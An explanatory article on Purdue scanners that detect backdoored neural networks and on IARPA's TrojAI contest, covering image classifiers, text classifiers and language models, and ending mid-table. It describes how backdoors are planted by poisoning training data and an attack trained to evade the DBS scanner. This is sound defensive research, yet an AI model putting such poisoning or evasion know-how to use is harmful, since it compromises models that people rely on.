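# Purdue's scanners for backdoored neural networks, from ABS to large language models

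## Hidden backdoors in neural networks and the TrojAI contest

A backdoor in a neural network, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. The pattern is the trigger, and the output the attacker wants is the target. A neural network consists of numerical weights, often millions, that come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody can find a backdoor by reading the network like code. Since 2019, a group around Xiangyu Zhang, a computer scientist at Purdue University, has built scanners, which are programs that take a trained network and score how likely it is to contain a backdoor. The group developed many of them for TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that was also a public contest.

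### How a backdoor gets in

In *ABS*, the paper on the group's first scanner, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe a simple backdoor they planted in an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target was the label "airplane". The classifier labels a photograph of a deer correctly, but stamping the rectangle on the photograph changes the label to "airplane", as it does for a ship or a frog.

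Attackers usually plant such a behaviour by poisoning the training data, as Gu, Liu and colleagues first showed in *BadNets*. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on a random subset of the training images and changes their labels to the target. Training then proceeds as normal. The network learns to recognise deer and ships, and it also learns to give the target label when the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows, because both reduce its errors on the training data.

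An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues measured how little the attack lowers accuracy on such images. They repeated the BadNets attack on four recognition tasks, poisoning between 10% and 20% of the training data. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right-hand corner that covered about 1% of the image. The attack success rate in the table is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class.

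| Task | Attack success rate | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy of a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

The largest loss of accuracy is 2.62 percentage points, which a customer would not notice because they have no clean version of the network to compare it with.

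Inspecting the training data is often not an option either, because the data sets are too large to check and many users download a finished network or buy one from a vendor without ever seeing the data. A scanner therefore has to decide whether a network contains a backdoor using only the trained network, including all its weights, and a few clean inputs, sometimes a single image per class. It has no access to the training data or any example of the trigger.

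### Searching for the trigger

Wang and colleagues' own answer to this task was Neural Cleanse, the method that Zhang's group set out to improve. It works by trigger inversion, which means searching by optimisation for an input pattern that forces the network to a chosen output. Neural Cleanse describes any stamped image by the formula

x' = (1 − mask) · x + mask · trigger

where x is the clean image and x' the stamped one. The trigger is a full-size picture of candidate pixel colours. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel: at 0 the original pixel stays, at 1 the trigger's colour replaces it, and in between the two blend. Because the mask can take any value in that range, an optimiser can compute how a slight change to each entry would alter the network's output, and improve mask and trigger together in small steps.

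For a given label, the optimiser looks for the mask and trigger that minimise

loss = misclassification term + λ · (sum of the mask)

over the clean images. The first term is small when the network assigns the stamped images to the chosen label with high probability. The second is small when the pattern covers few pixels. The weight λ sets the trade between them, and Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still flip.

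The program repeats this search for every label, because any of them could be the attacker's target. It finds a pattern each time, since changing enough pixels can make almost any network output a given label, such as "deer". In a clean network, the pattern has to overpower the real features of every other class, which takes many pixels. But if the network has been trained to respond to a trigger, the mask for the target label need be no larger than that trigger. An unusually small mask is therefore a sign of a backdoor.

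Neural Cleanse computes the median mask size over all labels and the typical distance from that median (the median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.4826). It flags any label whose mask is more than two such distances below the median. Suppose five labels yield masks of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 15 pixels. The median is 100 and the typical distance is 10 × 1.4826, or about 15. The last label's mask is 85 pixels below the median, which gives an anomaly index of 5.7.

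Wang and colleagues tried the rule on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. All six backdoored networks scored above 3, and every clean one scored below 2. Two of the six were made with an attack from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which Zhang's group published before it turned to detection. In those two, the inverted pattern appeared in a different part of the image from the planted trigger and was much smaller, roughly an eleventh of the trigger's size in one network and a sixth in the other. Trigger inversion may therefore find a working pattern other than the one the attacker uses.

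The method's main weakness is that it can find a pattern that works as a trigger but that nobody planted. On the CIFAR-10 classifier with the yellow rectangle, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it produced a shape that probably represents an airplane's wing. Only the random starting point determined which pattern it found. A wing is a natural trigger, a pattern that flips a network's outputs although nobody planted it, because it is a strong feature of some class. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a study from outside the group, reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. The reconstructed pattern resembled an airplane and worked almost perfectly on a class that nobody had poisoned.

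The size rule can also fail when an attacker chooses a large trigger, or one with no outline, such as a photo filter that recolours the whole image. In *BEAGLE*, a later paper by the Purdue group, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Its accuracy was 0.88 for patches that work on images of every class, but 0.53 for patches that work on only one class, and 0.55 and 0.45 for two Instagram filters. The paper presents a rival method, but its results fit the way Neural Cleanse works, which is to look for one small patch that makes a network misclassify images of every class.

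The loop over labels can also be slow. It took 5.2 hours on one graphics card for the face-recognition network with 1,283 people, though Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early on unpromising labels.

Yingqi Liu, then one of Zhang's doctoral students, led the work on ABS, which starts from single neurons and outperformed Neural Cleanse in the group's tests. His co-authors included Guanhong Tao, who has since moved to the University of Utah, and Shiqing Ma, who went from Purdue to Rutgers and then to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Guangyu Shen, also at Purdue, is the first author of the papers on several later scanners, including BAIT, which the group built for large language models.

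### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented TrojAI to possible contractors in February 2019. The U.S. Army Research Office issued the formal call, *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), on 2 May. Its running example was a sticky note on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car's classifier output "speed limit sign". The announcement cited Neural Cleanse as relevant but insufficient because such work looked for triggers at fixed pixels. A sticky note can appear in different places in the picture, at an angle or in poor light.

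The Army Research Office asked for software that takes a network and returns a probability between 0 and 1 that it contains a backdoor. It ruled out several easier routes:

- inspecting the training data or the training logs
- leaving the verdict to a human
- trying all possible triggers by brute force
- comparing the network with a copy known to be clean
- relying on knowledge of how the attacker inserted the backdoor

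Work began in 2020 and was planned to last two years. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of networks and to mitigation, which means removing a backdoor so that the network can be kept. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the main contractors were Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton. The Purdue researchers were on the Peraton team (Perspecta in the early years), and some of their entries are named Perspecta-PurdueRutgers.

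The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The test teams trained 19,264 networks for the contest, about half of them with backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Each round had its own type of network and its own data. In the first round, in June 2020, NIST published 1,000 image classifiers for the scanner teams to learn from and kept back 100 for testing and another 100 as a holdout set. Each team submitted its scanner in a software container. NIST ran the scanner on the hidden networks, in a virtual machine cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard that outside teams could also enter.

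Teams could submit about every 12 hours, often enough to tune a scanner to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set served to detect such tuning. In later rounds, teams also received far fewer sample networks, with 12 for one language-model round in 2024.

The triggers also became harder to detect. For the first stage, the Army Research Office specified a single-coloured polygon with at most 12 sides, covering between 2% and 25% of the object in the picture, that made the network assign images of every class to the same target class. Later image rounds had up to four triggers in one network. Some worked only on one class of object, at one position or in one colour, and others were filters over the whole image. From 2021 the contest moved on to text classifiers, then to object detectors and finally to large language models, where Reese and colleagues still consider backdoor detection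 unsolved.

Natural triggers caused problems throughout the contest. The test teams trained their networks to high accuracy and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a network without tampering with it. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue. Often the scanner had detected an ordinary weakness in a clean network, and the teams had to write filters to remove such cases.

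### How the contest kept score

The first official measure was cross-entropy, which is calculated from the probability p that a scanner gives each network of having a backdoor. The penalty is −ln(p) if the network has one and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The scanner's score is the average penalty over all networks, so lower is better. A scanner that always answers 50% scores 0.693. The Army Research Office set the goal for each stage halfway between the score for guessing and a perfect score of 0. For an even mix of clean and backdoored networks, that goal is 0.347, which Cheng and colleagues equate with an accuracy of roughly 0.91.

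The other measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that the scanner scores a random backdoored network above a random clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The two measures can diverge, as a made-up test with four networks shows.

| Network | Truth | Scanner's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| B | backdoored | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| C | clean | 0.3 | 0.36 |
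| D | clean | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Both backdoored networks score above both clean ones, so all four backdoored-clean pairs are ranked correctly and the ROC-AUC is 1.0. The cross-entropy is still 0.29 because the scanner's probabilities were moderate, but extreme probabilities risk a larger loss. A scanner that is 99% confident about each of four networks and wrong about one has a loss of 4.6 on that network and an average of 1.16, much worse than guessing. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1.

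NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports results with the same pattern. Perspecta's entry had a cross-entropy of 0.281 on the holdout set, nearly the same as in the four-network example, but its ROC-AUC was 0.92. Two other teams met the goal on the test set but missed it on the holdout set, with cross-entropies of 0.399 and 0.414.

IARPA eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. Reese and colleagues explain that the early scanners often gave probabilities on the correct side of 50% but lost points for calibration, which took up much of the teams' time. ROC-AUC is less useful to anyone who wants to use a scanner outside the contest, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A scanner that gave the four networks 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would also get a perfect 1.0, but a customer with one network to check would not know where to set the threshold. In its *Results* guide,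 NIST cautions that the leaderboard's cross-entropy scores are evidence about the data set in question, not about a scanner's general quality.

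## Scanning image classifiers, 2019 to 2021: ABS, K-Arm and Ex-Ray

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger label by label, without information about where in the network a backdoor might be. ABS first looks for a neuron that could carry the backdoor, then searches for a trigger. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the nineteenth-century technique of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the response.

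### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. Poisoned training makes the trigger a strong feature of the target label, and Liu and colleagues reasoned that one or a few neurons will represent this feature. Setting such a neuron to the right activation should then produce the target label even without the trigger. Because the trigger works on every image, changing the activation should also work on any image, so ABS needs only one clean image per label.

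The paper illustrates the idea with a small network that has two outputs, "airplane" and "car", and two neurons, α and β, in an inner layer. On a clean image, α's activation is 20, β's is 0, and the "car" output is 0.1. ABS holds β at 0, sets α to other values, and runs the rest of the network for each one. When α is near 70, the "car" output jumps to 1.2, enough to change the label. Varying β produces no such peak. The trigger in this network raises α to 70, so ABS has found the compromised neuron without seeing the trigger.

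In a real network ABS does this for every neuron, holding the rest of its layer at the values from the clean image. The neuron stimulation function is the curve that relates one neuron's activation to one output. In principle a program can compute it exactly. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the curve consists of straight segments that meet at turning points. If each layer has N neurons, the next layer can create about N segments, and the layer after that can break each of them into N more. Over k layers the work grows as O(N^k), or N multiplied by itself k times. With 100 neurons per layer and three layers, that is up to a million segments for one neuron. The worst case is rare, but the exact method still took hours on a large network.

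ABS therefore samples the curve, starting from the neuron's activation on the clean image and moving to higher and lower values until the curves for all outputs become straight lines. Where three neighbouring points do not lie roughly on a line, it adds points between them. It also staggers the points for different outputs, so a narrow peak missed on one curve may still show up as a bend in another.

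ABS then ranks the neurons. For each neuron and label, it measures the lift, the height of the curve's peak above the output for the unaltered image. It keeps the smallest lift across all images from other classes, because an ordinary neuron may raise a label strongly on some images and hardly at all on others. The neuron's score is the gap in this minimum lift between its top two labels. If a neuron's minimum lift is 9 for "airplane" and 2 for the next label, its score is 7. A neuron with minimum lifts of 9 and 8 scores only 1, and probably represents a feature that both classes share.

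A high score doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because there may be no image that can activate the neuron that strongly. In one handwritten-digit network, an ordinary neuron had much the same curve as a compromised one, but no input raised it above 1.8, while the trigger raised the compromised neuron to 10.4. ABS therefore runs trigger inversion for the ten highest-scoring neurons. The inversion optimises for high activation in the chosen neuron, little change in the others in its layer and a small mask. To find triggers that are image filters, ABS replaces the patch with a transformation that recomputes each pixel from its own value and the maximum, minimum and average of the surrounding pixels.

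The search uses 30% of the available images, and ABS tests the resulting pattern on the rest. ABS flags the network if the attack success rate on these held-out images is an outlier compared with the results for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

### How well ABS worked

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six data sets. The triggers included coloured patches, faint changes spread over the whole image and two Instagram filters. The inverted triggers had a success rate of at least 90% in every group of backdoored networks but one. The exception was a traffic-sign detector with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, where the rate was 77%. The highest rate on a clean network was 80%, on CIFAR-10.

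On CIFAR-10, the paper reports detection rates of 98% to 100% for ABS on patches and faint perturbations. Neural Cleanse reached 60% to 73% with the full training set and 7% to 27% with one image per label. The ABS rate is the average success rate of its inverted triggers, while the Neural Cleanse rate is the share of networks in which it identified the right target, so the two are not strictly comparable.

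The size of the triggers, about 6% of the image, also put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage. On VGG19 models, it detected all triggers that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none of the larger ones. ABS also has a size limit, set by the user. Its inverted triggers had a success rate of at least 85% when the limit was no smaller than the planted trigger. The rate fell to 40% when the limit was 6% of the image and the planted trigger covered 25%.

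ABS was also faster than Neural Cleanse. It scanned a face-recognition network that recognizes 2,622 people in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96. The group also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection. In one age classifier, a reverse-engineered patch moved 88% of the test images into the 25-to-32 age group, while the highest rate for any other age classifier was 57%. It is unknown whether anyone had planted a backdoor in the classifier with the 88% rate.

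ABS assumes that one trigger works on images of every class and that raising a single neuron is enough to raise the target's output. The researchers tested the first assumption on a network with ten triggers, each working on only one class. ABS found nine of them, but in a clean network it also found a pattern for "deer" that worked on every test image. To test the second assumption, the researchers trained networks to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected these networks, but it had to run trigger inversion for 40 neurons instead of ten.

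TrojAI was harder for ABS. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues describe a first-round network whose compromised neuron ranked 134th, too low for ABS to try it. They report that ABS averaged 69% accuracy across the training sets of the first four rounds.

### K-Arm: sharing out the search time

K-Arm, the scanner in that paper, returns to searching by label but spends the time differently. Many TrojAI triggers worked on only one class, the victim class, so a scanner has to consider every pair of victim and target. A network with N classes requires N searches for triggers that work on all classes and N × (N − 1) for single pairs, or N² in total. For 23 classes, that is 529 searches. Neural Cleanse could not finish such a network in 15 hours, and the second TrojAI round allowed ten minutes. (The number of searches grows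 further in object detectors, where Reese and colleagues report scans of about 50 hours.)

Neural Cleanse's early stopping keeps only the labels with the smallest masks after ten steps. In some backdoored networks, the target label's mask is still large at that point and shrinks later. With early stopping, accuracy over the four rounds was 58%.

Shen and colleagues based their alternative on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must repeatedly choose which of several slot machines to play without knowing their odds. K-Arm treats each label or victim-target pair as an arm. A pull is a short stretch of trigger inversion that ends when the optimiser finds a smaller mask that still flips at least 99% of the images, or when it runs out of steps. K-Arm first pulls every arm twice. It then picks the arm with the best score 70% of the time and a random arm otherwise, so that a label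 with a poor start can get another chance.

The score for label l is

A(l) = (first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + 100,000 / current mask size

where the first mask is the first one that worked for that label. (The published formula subtracts the two sizes in the opposite order, which would penalise a shrinking mask, contrary to the paper's own explanation.) Suppose label A's mask has shrunk from 900 to 800 pixels in 10 seconds, and label B's from 3,000 to 1,500. A scores 10 + 125 = 135 and B scores 150 + 67 = 217, so B gets the next pull although its mask is nearly twice as large.

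Speed matters because the optimiser often finds a fairly small mask for a clean label early and then gets stuck, while the mask for the true target keeps shrinking. In samples of 100 backdoored networks per round, the target had the smallest mask in 60% to 70% of networks after the first pulls and in about 90% by the end. As progress slows, the second term dominates and favours small masks. K-Arm flags a TrojAI network if its smallest mask is below 300 pixels.

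Two additions made the method practical. The first drops unpromising arms before the search starts. Poisoned training links the victims' ordinary features to the target label, which slightly raises the target's output even on clean images, so K-Arm keeps only labels whose output is consistently in the top quarter. This cut the arms for a 1,000-class network to 20. The second searches each pair in both directions, because a planted trigger tends to work in only one, whereas a small patch can usually turn either class into the other if the two merely look alike.

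| Version of K-Arm, rounds 2 to 4 | Accuracy | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit search only | 79% | 1,773 seconds |
| With unpromising arms dropped | 78% | 138 seconds |
| With both additions | 89% | 278 seconds |

The bandit search alone was slower than ABS in all three rounds, so K-Arm's speed advantage came from dropping arms. Reese and colleagues put K-Arm's overall time saving at 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. The two-way search, which targets natural triggers, added about 11 percentage points of accuracy.

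### Ex-Ray: separating planted from natural triggers

The group had found natural triggers in its first tests of ABS. On some clean CIFAR-10 networks, ABS reverse-engineered a pattern that resembled deer antlers and made the networks label up to 80% of the test images as "deer". Most deer in that data set have antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels with the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made the network label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

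Such cases were common in the second TrojAI round. The networks classified artificial traffic signs, and two classes could both be blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. A patch resembling that symbol was enough to make a network mistake one class for the other. A scanner could not use size to tell such a patch from a planted trigger, because the planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

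Ex-Ray runs after another scanner has found a trigger. It checks whether the trigger works through the features that normally distinguish the victim class from the target class. If it does, the trigger is natural. The method, symmetric feature differencing, compares feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of activations that records where one learned feature appears in an image.

1. Ex-Ray runs clean images of the victim and target classes through the network up to a late layer and records their feature maps.
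2. It looks for the smallest set of maps that exchanges the labels when swapped between the two classes: victim images become "target" and target images become "victim". The result is a mask, M1, with a number between 0 and 1 for each map, where 1 means a full swap and 0.5 an even blend.
3. It repeats the search with the victim images and copies of them that carry the inverted trigger. This second mask, M2, represents the trigger's own features.
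4. It compares the masks and treats the trigger as natural if they overlap enough.

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains the swap with two people whose faces differ only at the nose. Exchanging their noses exchanges their identities. Exchanging their mouths as well would have the same effect but is unnecessary, so the smallest set contains only the nose.

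The condition for a natural trigger is

sum(min(M1, M2)) > threshold × min(sum(M1), sum(M2))

where min(M1, M2) takes the smaller of the two numbers for each feature map. If M1 is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 1) and M2 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 1.5, all of the smaller mask, and the trigger looks natural. If M2 is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5), the overlap is only 0.5 out of 2.5. As a further check, Ex-Ray tests whether each mask also exchanges the labels in the other comparison, since two different sets of maps can do the same job. It clears a network only if all the triggers found in it are natural.

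The swap has to work in both directions because a patch can flip a label by hiding the victim's features as well as by adding the target's, and a one-way search can miss the hidden features. On second-round networks with polygon triggers, accuracy was 88% with the two-way swap and 82% to 83% with either direction alone.

The next table shows how adding Ex-Ray to three scanners affected their results on those second-round networks. SRI International's scanner consists of a trigger generator and a trained classifier that labels the network as clean or backdoored. Liu and colleagues tested the generator separately with a simpler decision rule, and tested the complete scanner on a smaller set of 304 networks.

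| Scanner | Backdoored networks flagged, before and after | Clean networks flagged, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 254, 198 | 218, 19 | 71%, 88% |
| Neural Cleanse | 180, 127 | 332, 73 | 48%, 73% |
| SRI, generator only | 164, 112 | 272, 97 | 54%, 69% |
| SRI, complete | 120, 119 | 17, 9 | 86%, 88% |

Across all the TrojAI and ImageNet sets in the study, the gain from Ex-Ray was 17 to 41 percentage points for ABS, 25 for Neural Cleanse and 2 to 15 for SRI's scanner. With ABS, Ex-Ray removed 199 false alarms in the second round but also cleared 56 backdoored networks that ABS had caught. That trade-off suits a contest with many clean networks better than a setting where one missed backdoor would do serious harm.

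In one backdoored network, Ex-Ray mistook the trigger, a red polygon, for a natural one because the victim and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders. An attacker can exploit this weakness. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues used pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the target "dog". ABS with Ex-Ray detected all ten networks when the piece was 80 pixels in size, but only half when it was 200. But the larger piece also made clean networks classify 70% of images as "dog", so the attacker gained little by planting it.

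From the third round on, IARPA also tried to suppress natural triggers by training the networks on adversarial examples. The triggers became less common, but ABS still flagged 208 of 504 clean networks in the third round when looking for patches.

The Purdue researchers argue that natural triggers are inevitable and that nobody should blame a network or its makers for them. Reese and colleagues emphasize the risk more. They found that networks often develop such weaknesses by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these like a planted trigger. On this view, some of the scanners' false alarms reflect real flaws, although TrojAI counted them as errors.

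### Scores in the image rounds

The final report lists the results of Purdue, SRI and Indiana University Bloomington, three teams that used trigger inversion. Each cell gives ROC-AUC first and cross-entropy second.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | 0.91, 0.30 | not listed | not listed |
| 2, August 2020 | 0.91, 0.34 | 0.88, 0.47 | 0.71, 6.19 |
| 3, December 2020 | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.91, 0.37 | 0.65, 1.54 |
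| 4, February 2021 | 0.90, 0.32 | 0.93, 0.34 | 0.61, 1.35 |

Purdue met the cross-entropy goal of 0.347 in all four rounds. In February 2021, SRI ranked the networks better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 to Purdue's 0.90, but Purdue's probabilities were slightly better calibrated. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 is far worse than guessing, which suggests confident wrong answers.

According to the group's two papers from 2021, these results came from different scanners, with K-Arm leading the leaderboard in the first and third rounds and ABS with Ex-Ray leading in the second and fourth. It is less clear how much either improved on ABS alone, for which Shen and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.56 in the third round and Liu and colleagues report 0.82, probably because they used different settings. The final report's list also leaves out methods that look for statistical anomalies in a network's weights,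 so it cannot show whether Purdue had the best scanner overall.

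## Scanning text classifiers and object detectors, 2021 to 2024: PICCOLO, DBS and ODSCAN

Trigger inversion works on images because the optimiser can adjust pixels gradually. Words are discrete, so the optimiser cannot change "poor" into "great" in small steps. When TrojAI moved on to text in March 2021, Zhang's group needed another way to search for triggers.

### Why gradients stop at the words

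A text classifier first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a dictionary of about 30,000 tokens. The network uses each number to look up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of 768 values that represents the token's meaning. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, combines the embeddings, and a small classifier turns the result into a label such as "positive". Every step after the lookup is continuous, but the lookup is not. Tokens 2,126 and 2,127 may have nothing in common, so a gradient cannot indicate which token to try next.

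An optimiser can skip the lookup and adjust the embedding directly. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows how this fails on a network from the sixth TrojAI round whose trigger was the word "immensity". The optimiser found an embedding that flipped the classification of all 20 sample sentences, but no word has that embedding. The nearest word, "lankan", had an attack success rate of 25%.

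Another approach, GBDA, replaces each token number with a list of weights, one for every token in the dictionary, and optimises the weights. It came from research on adversarial text, and the Purdue group adapted it as a baseline. In one example, the real trigger was "immensity", which BERT splits into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA optimised three tokens independently and arrived at "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word. These tokens reached 70%, while the real trigger reached 100%.

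### PICCOLO: finding likely trigger words

PICCOLO applies the weights to whole words. It uses a vocabulary of 7,000 common words and describes an unknown word by a vector x of 7,000 probabilities that add up to 1. It then replaces the table lookup with two matrix products:

e = x · (word-to-token matrix) · (token-to-embedding matrix)

The word-to-token matrix lists the tokens of every word, padded to seven tokens, the length of the longest word. The other matrix is the network's embedding table. For a known word, x is 1 at that word's position and 0 elsewhere, so the products pick out the same rows as the lookup and the network behaves as before. For an unknown word, x holds a probability for each word, and the products give an average of the embeddings weighted by those probabilities. Suppose "good" has the embedding (2, 0) and "bad" has (0, 4). Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 then give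 (1.5, 1). A small change in the probabilities changes this average slightly, so a gradient can be computed.

Raising the probability of "immensity" raises the probabilities of its tokens "im", "men" and "sity" together, and PICCOLO recovered the word in the sixth-round example. When Liu and colleagues switched from words back to tokens, accuracy on that round's test set fell from 91% to 82%.

Long triggers are harder to recover. Another sixth-round network had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it had a high success rate. The combination of "discern", "belief" and "commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the inverted vector. Testing every set of three words from the top 330 would take almost six million tries.

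PICCOLO therefore does not try to recover the exact trigger. If the likely words do not flip enough sentences themselves, it tests whether the network is unusually sensitive to the presence of any one of them:

1. It inserts the word at random positions in half of a set of sentences and records the embedding that the transformer produces for each sentence as a whole.
2. It trains a linear model to predict from this embedding whether the word is present. The model's weights, θ, show which dimensions of the embedding encode the word.
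3. It varies each dimension over its usual range and measures how much the gap between the outputs for the target and victim labels changes. These measurements form an importance vector, I.
4. It multiplies θ and I entry by entry, adds up the products, and flags the network if the sum exceeds a threshold.

If θ is (2, 0, 1) and I is (5, 1, 0), the sum is 10, because the classifier relies heavily on the dimension that encodes the word. If I is (0, 5, 1), the sum is 1. Poisoned training ties the target label to the trigger, so the classifier should learn to rely on at least some of the trigger's words. The test also requires that a linear model can detect a word from the sentence embedding. Liu and colleagues checked this on an ordinary BERT model with 500 random words and found an average accuracy above 90%. They set the threshold empirically, at about the highest value any word produces in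 a clean network.

PICCOLO's evaluation covered 3,839 networks, 1,932 of them backdoored, with seven architectures and 17 kinds of backdoor. Most of the networks came from TrojAI, but others were backdoored with two attacks that have no fixed trigger words. Hidden Killer rewrites a sentence to fit a certain structure, such as opening with a "when you" clause, and Combination Lock replaces words with synonyms chosen by a secret model. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was around 0.9 on all the attacks. GBDA reached 0.70, and T-Miner, which trains a text generator to produce triggers, reached 0.53.

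PICCOLO ranked first in the sixth and seventh TrojAI rounds but did not win the fifth. Liu and colleagues attribute that loss to the many triggers shared by the training and test sets, which a classifier trained on the sample networks could learn to recognise.

### DBS: raising and lowering the temperature

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, returned to tokens. Their scanner, DBS, also optimises a weighted average, but it aims to end with real tokens that work as a trigger. This is difficult because a network is trained only on real tokens, which leaves its behaviour on blends largely undefined. Many blends change the classification of every sentence even in a clean network.

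DBS controls the blend through the softmax function, which turns adjustable scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(score j / λ) / sum of exp(score k / λ) over all tokens k

The number λ is the temperature. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are as follows.

| Temperature | "blue" (score 2) | "river" (score 1) | "chair" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
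| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% |

DBS needs a low temperature at the end to give nearly all the weight to one token, but a low temperature also keeps the search stuck on that token. Suppose the planted trigger is "chair" and the optimiser raises its score from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the weight of "chair" rises from 19% to 27%, which can noticeably change the output. At 0.25, it rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%, and the output hardly changes. The search therefore stays at "blue", which has nearly all the weight but flips few sentences.

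DBS starts at a high temperature and regularly checks the loss, which is low when the current blend flips the sentences. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature. Otherwise it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores. A search stuck at 0.25 therefore resumes at 1.25 from a different point. The method assumes that the planted trigger has a low loss at every temperature. If so, lowering the temperature should narrow the search without excluding the trigger, and a high loss reliably indicates that the search is stuck. Shen and colleagues found that DBS gave many false alarms when it never lowered the temperature and missed many backdoors when it never raised it.

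DBS was tested on 1,584 networks from TrojAI's text rounds and 120 with other attacks. The baselines were T-Miner and three methods adapted from research on adversarial text. The table gives accuracy on the test sets.

| Round and task | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic algorithm | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 52.0% |
| 7, names of people and places | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.8% | not listed |
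| 8, question answering | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 66.7% | not listed |

The largest margins were 12.2 percentage points over UAT, 23.0 over ASCC, 27.8 over the genetic algorithm and 43.4 over T-Miner. A scan took about three to ten minutes, similar to UAT and ASCC.

On the 120 other networks, accuracy was 95% for Hidden Killer, 100% for Combination Lock and 87.5% for SOS, an attack that trains the network to respond only to the complete trigger phrase. But Shen and colleagues used a loss threshold of 0.3 for Hidden Killer and Combination Lock and 1 for SOS, and a user who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know which to use.

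An inverted trigger can also help remove a backdoor. Shen and colleagues retrained 60 backdoored networks to keep their answers on clean text and stop giving the target output when the inverted trigger was present. According to the paper's introduction, the average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. (The rates for the three tasks give a starting average of 97.8%, so two digits may have been swapped.) The success rate for question answering was still 9%. Accuracy on clean text fell by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

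The group also trained backdoors to evade DBS by keeping the loss on trigger inputs from becoming very small. The strongest version reduced DBS's detection accuracy to between 55% and 65%, but its trigger worked only about half the time. With a milder version, the trigger worked around 80% of the time and DBS's accuracy was 80% to 85%.

### PICCOLO and DBS on newer models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Penn State University later used both scanners as baselines in *CSO-LLM*. They fine-tuned recent language models as classifiers and planted either the phrase "Tell me seriously" or the token "mb" as the trigger. Each setting had ten backdoored and ten clean models, and a detection counted only if the scanner also identified the right target. The next table covers the smallest of the four models they used, Google's Flan-T5-small, which sorted film reviews into two classes, and the largest,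 Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which sorted questions into seven topics.

| Scanner | Reviews: backdoored found, clean flagged | Topics: backdoored found, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 4 to 9 of 10, 0 of 10 | 0 to 1 of 10, 0 of 10 |
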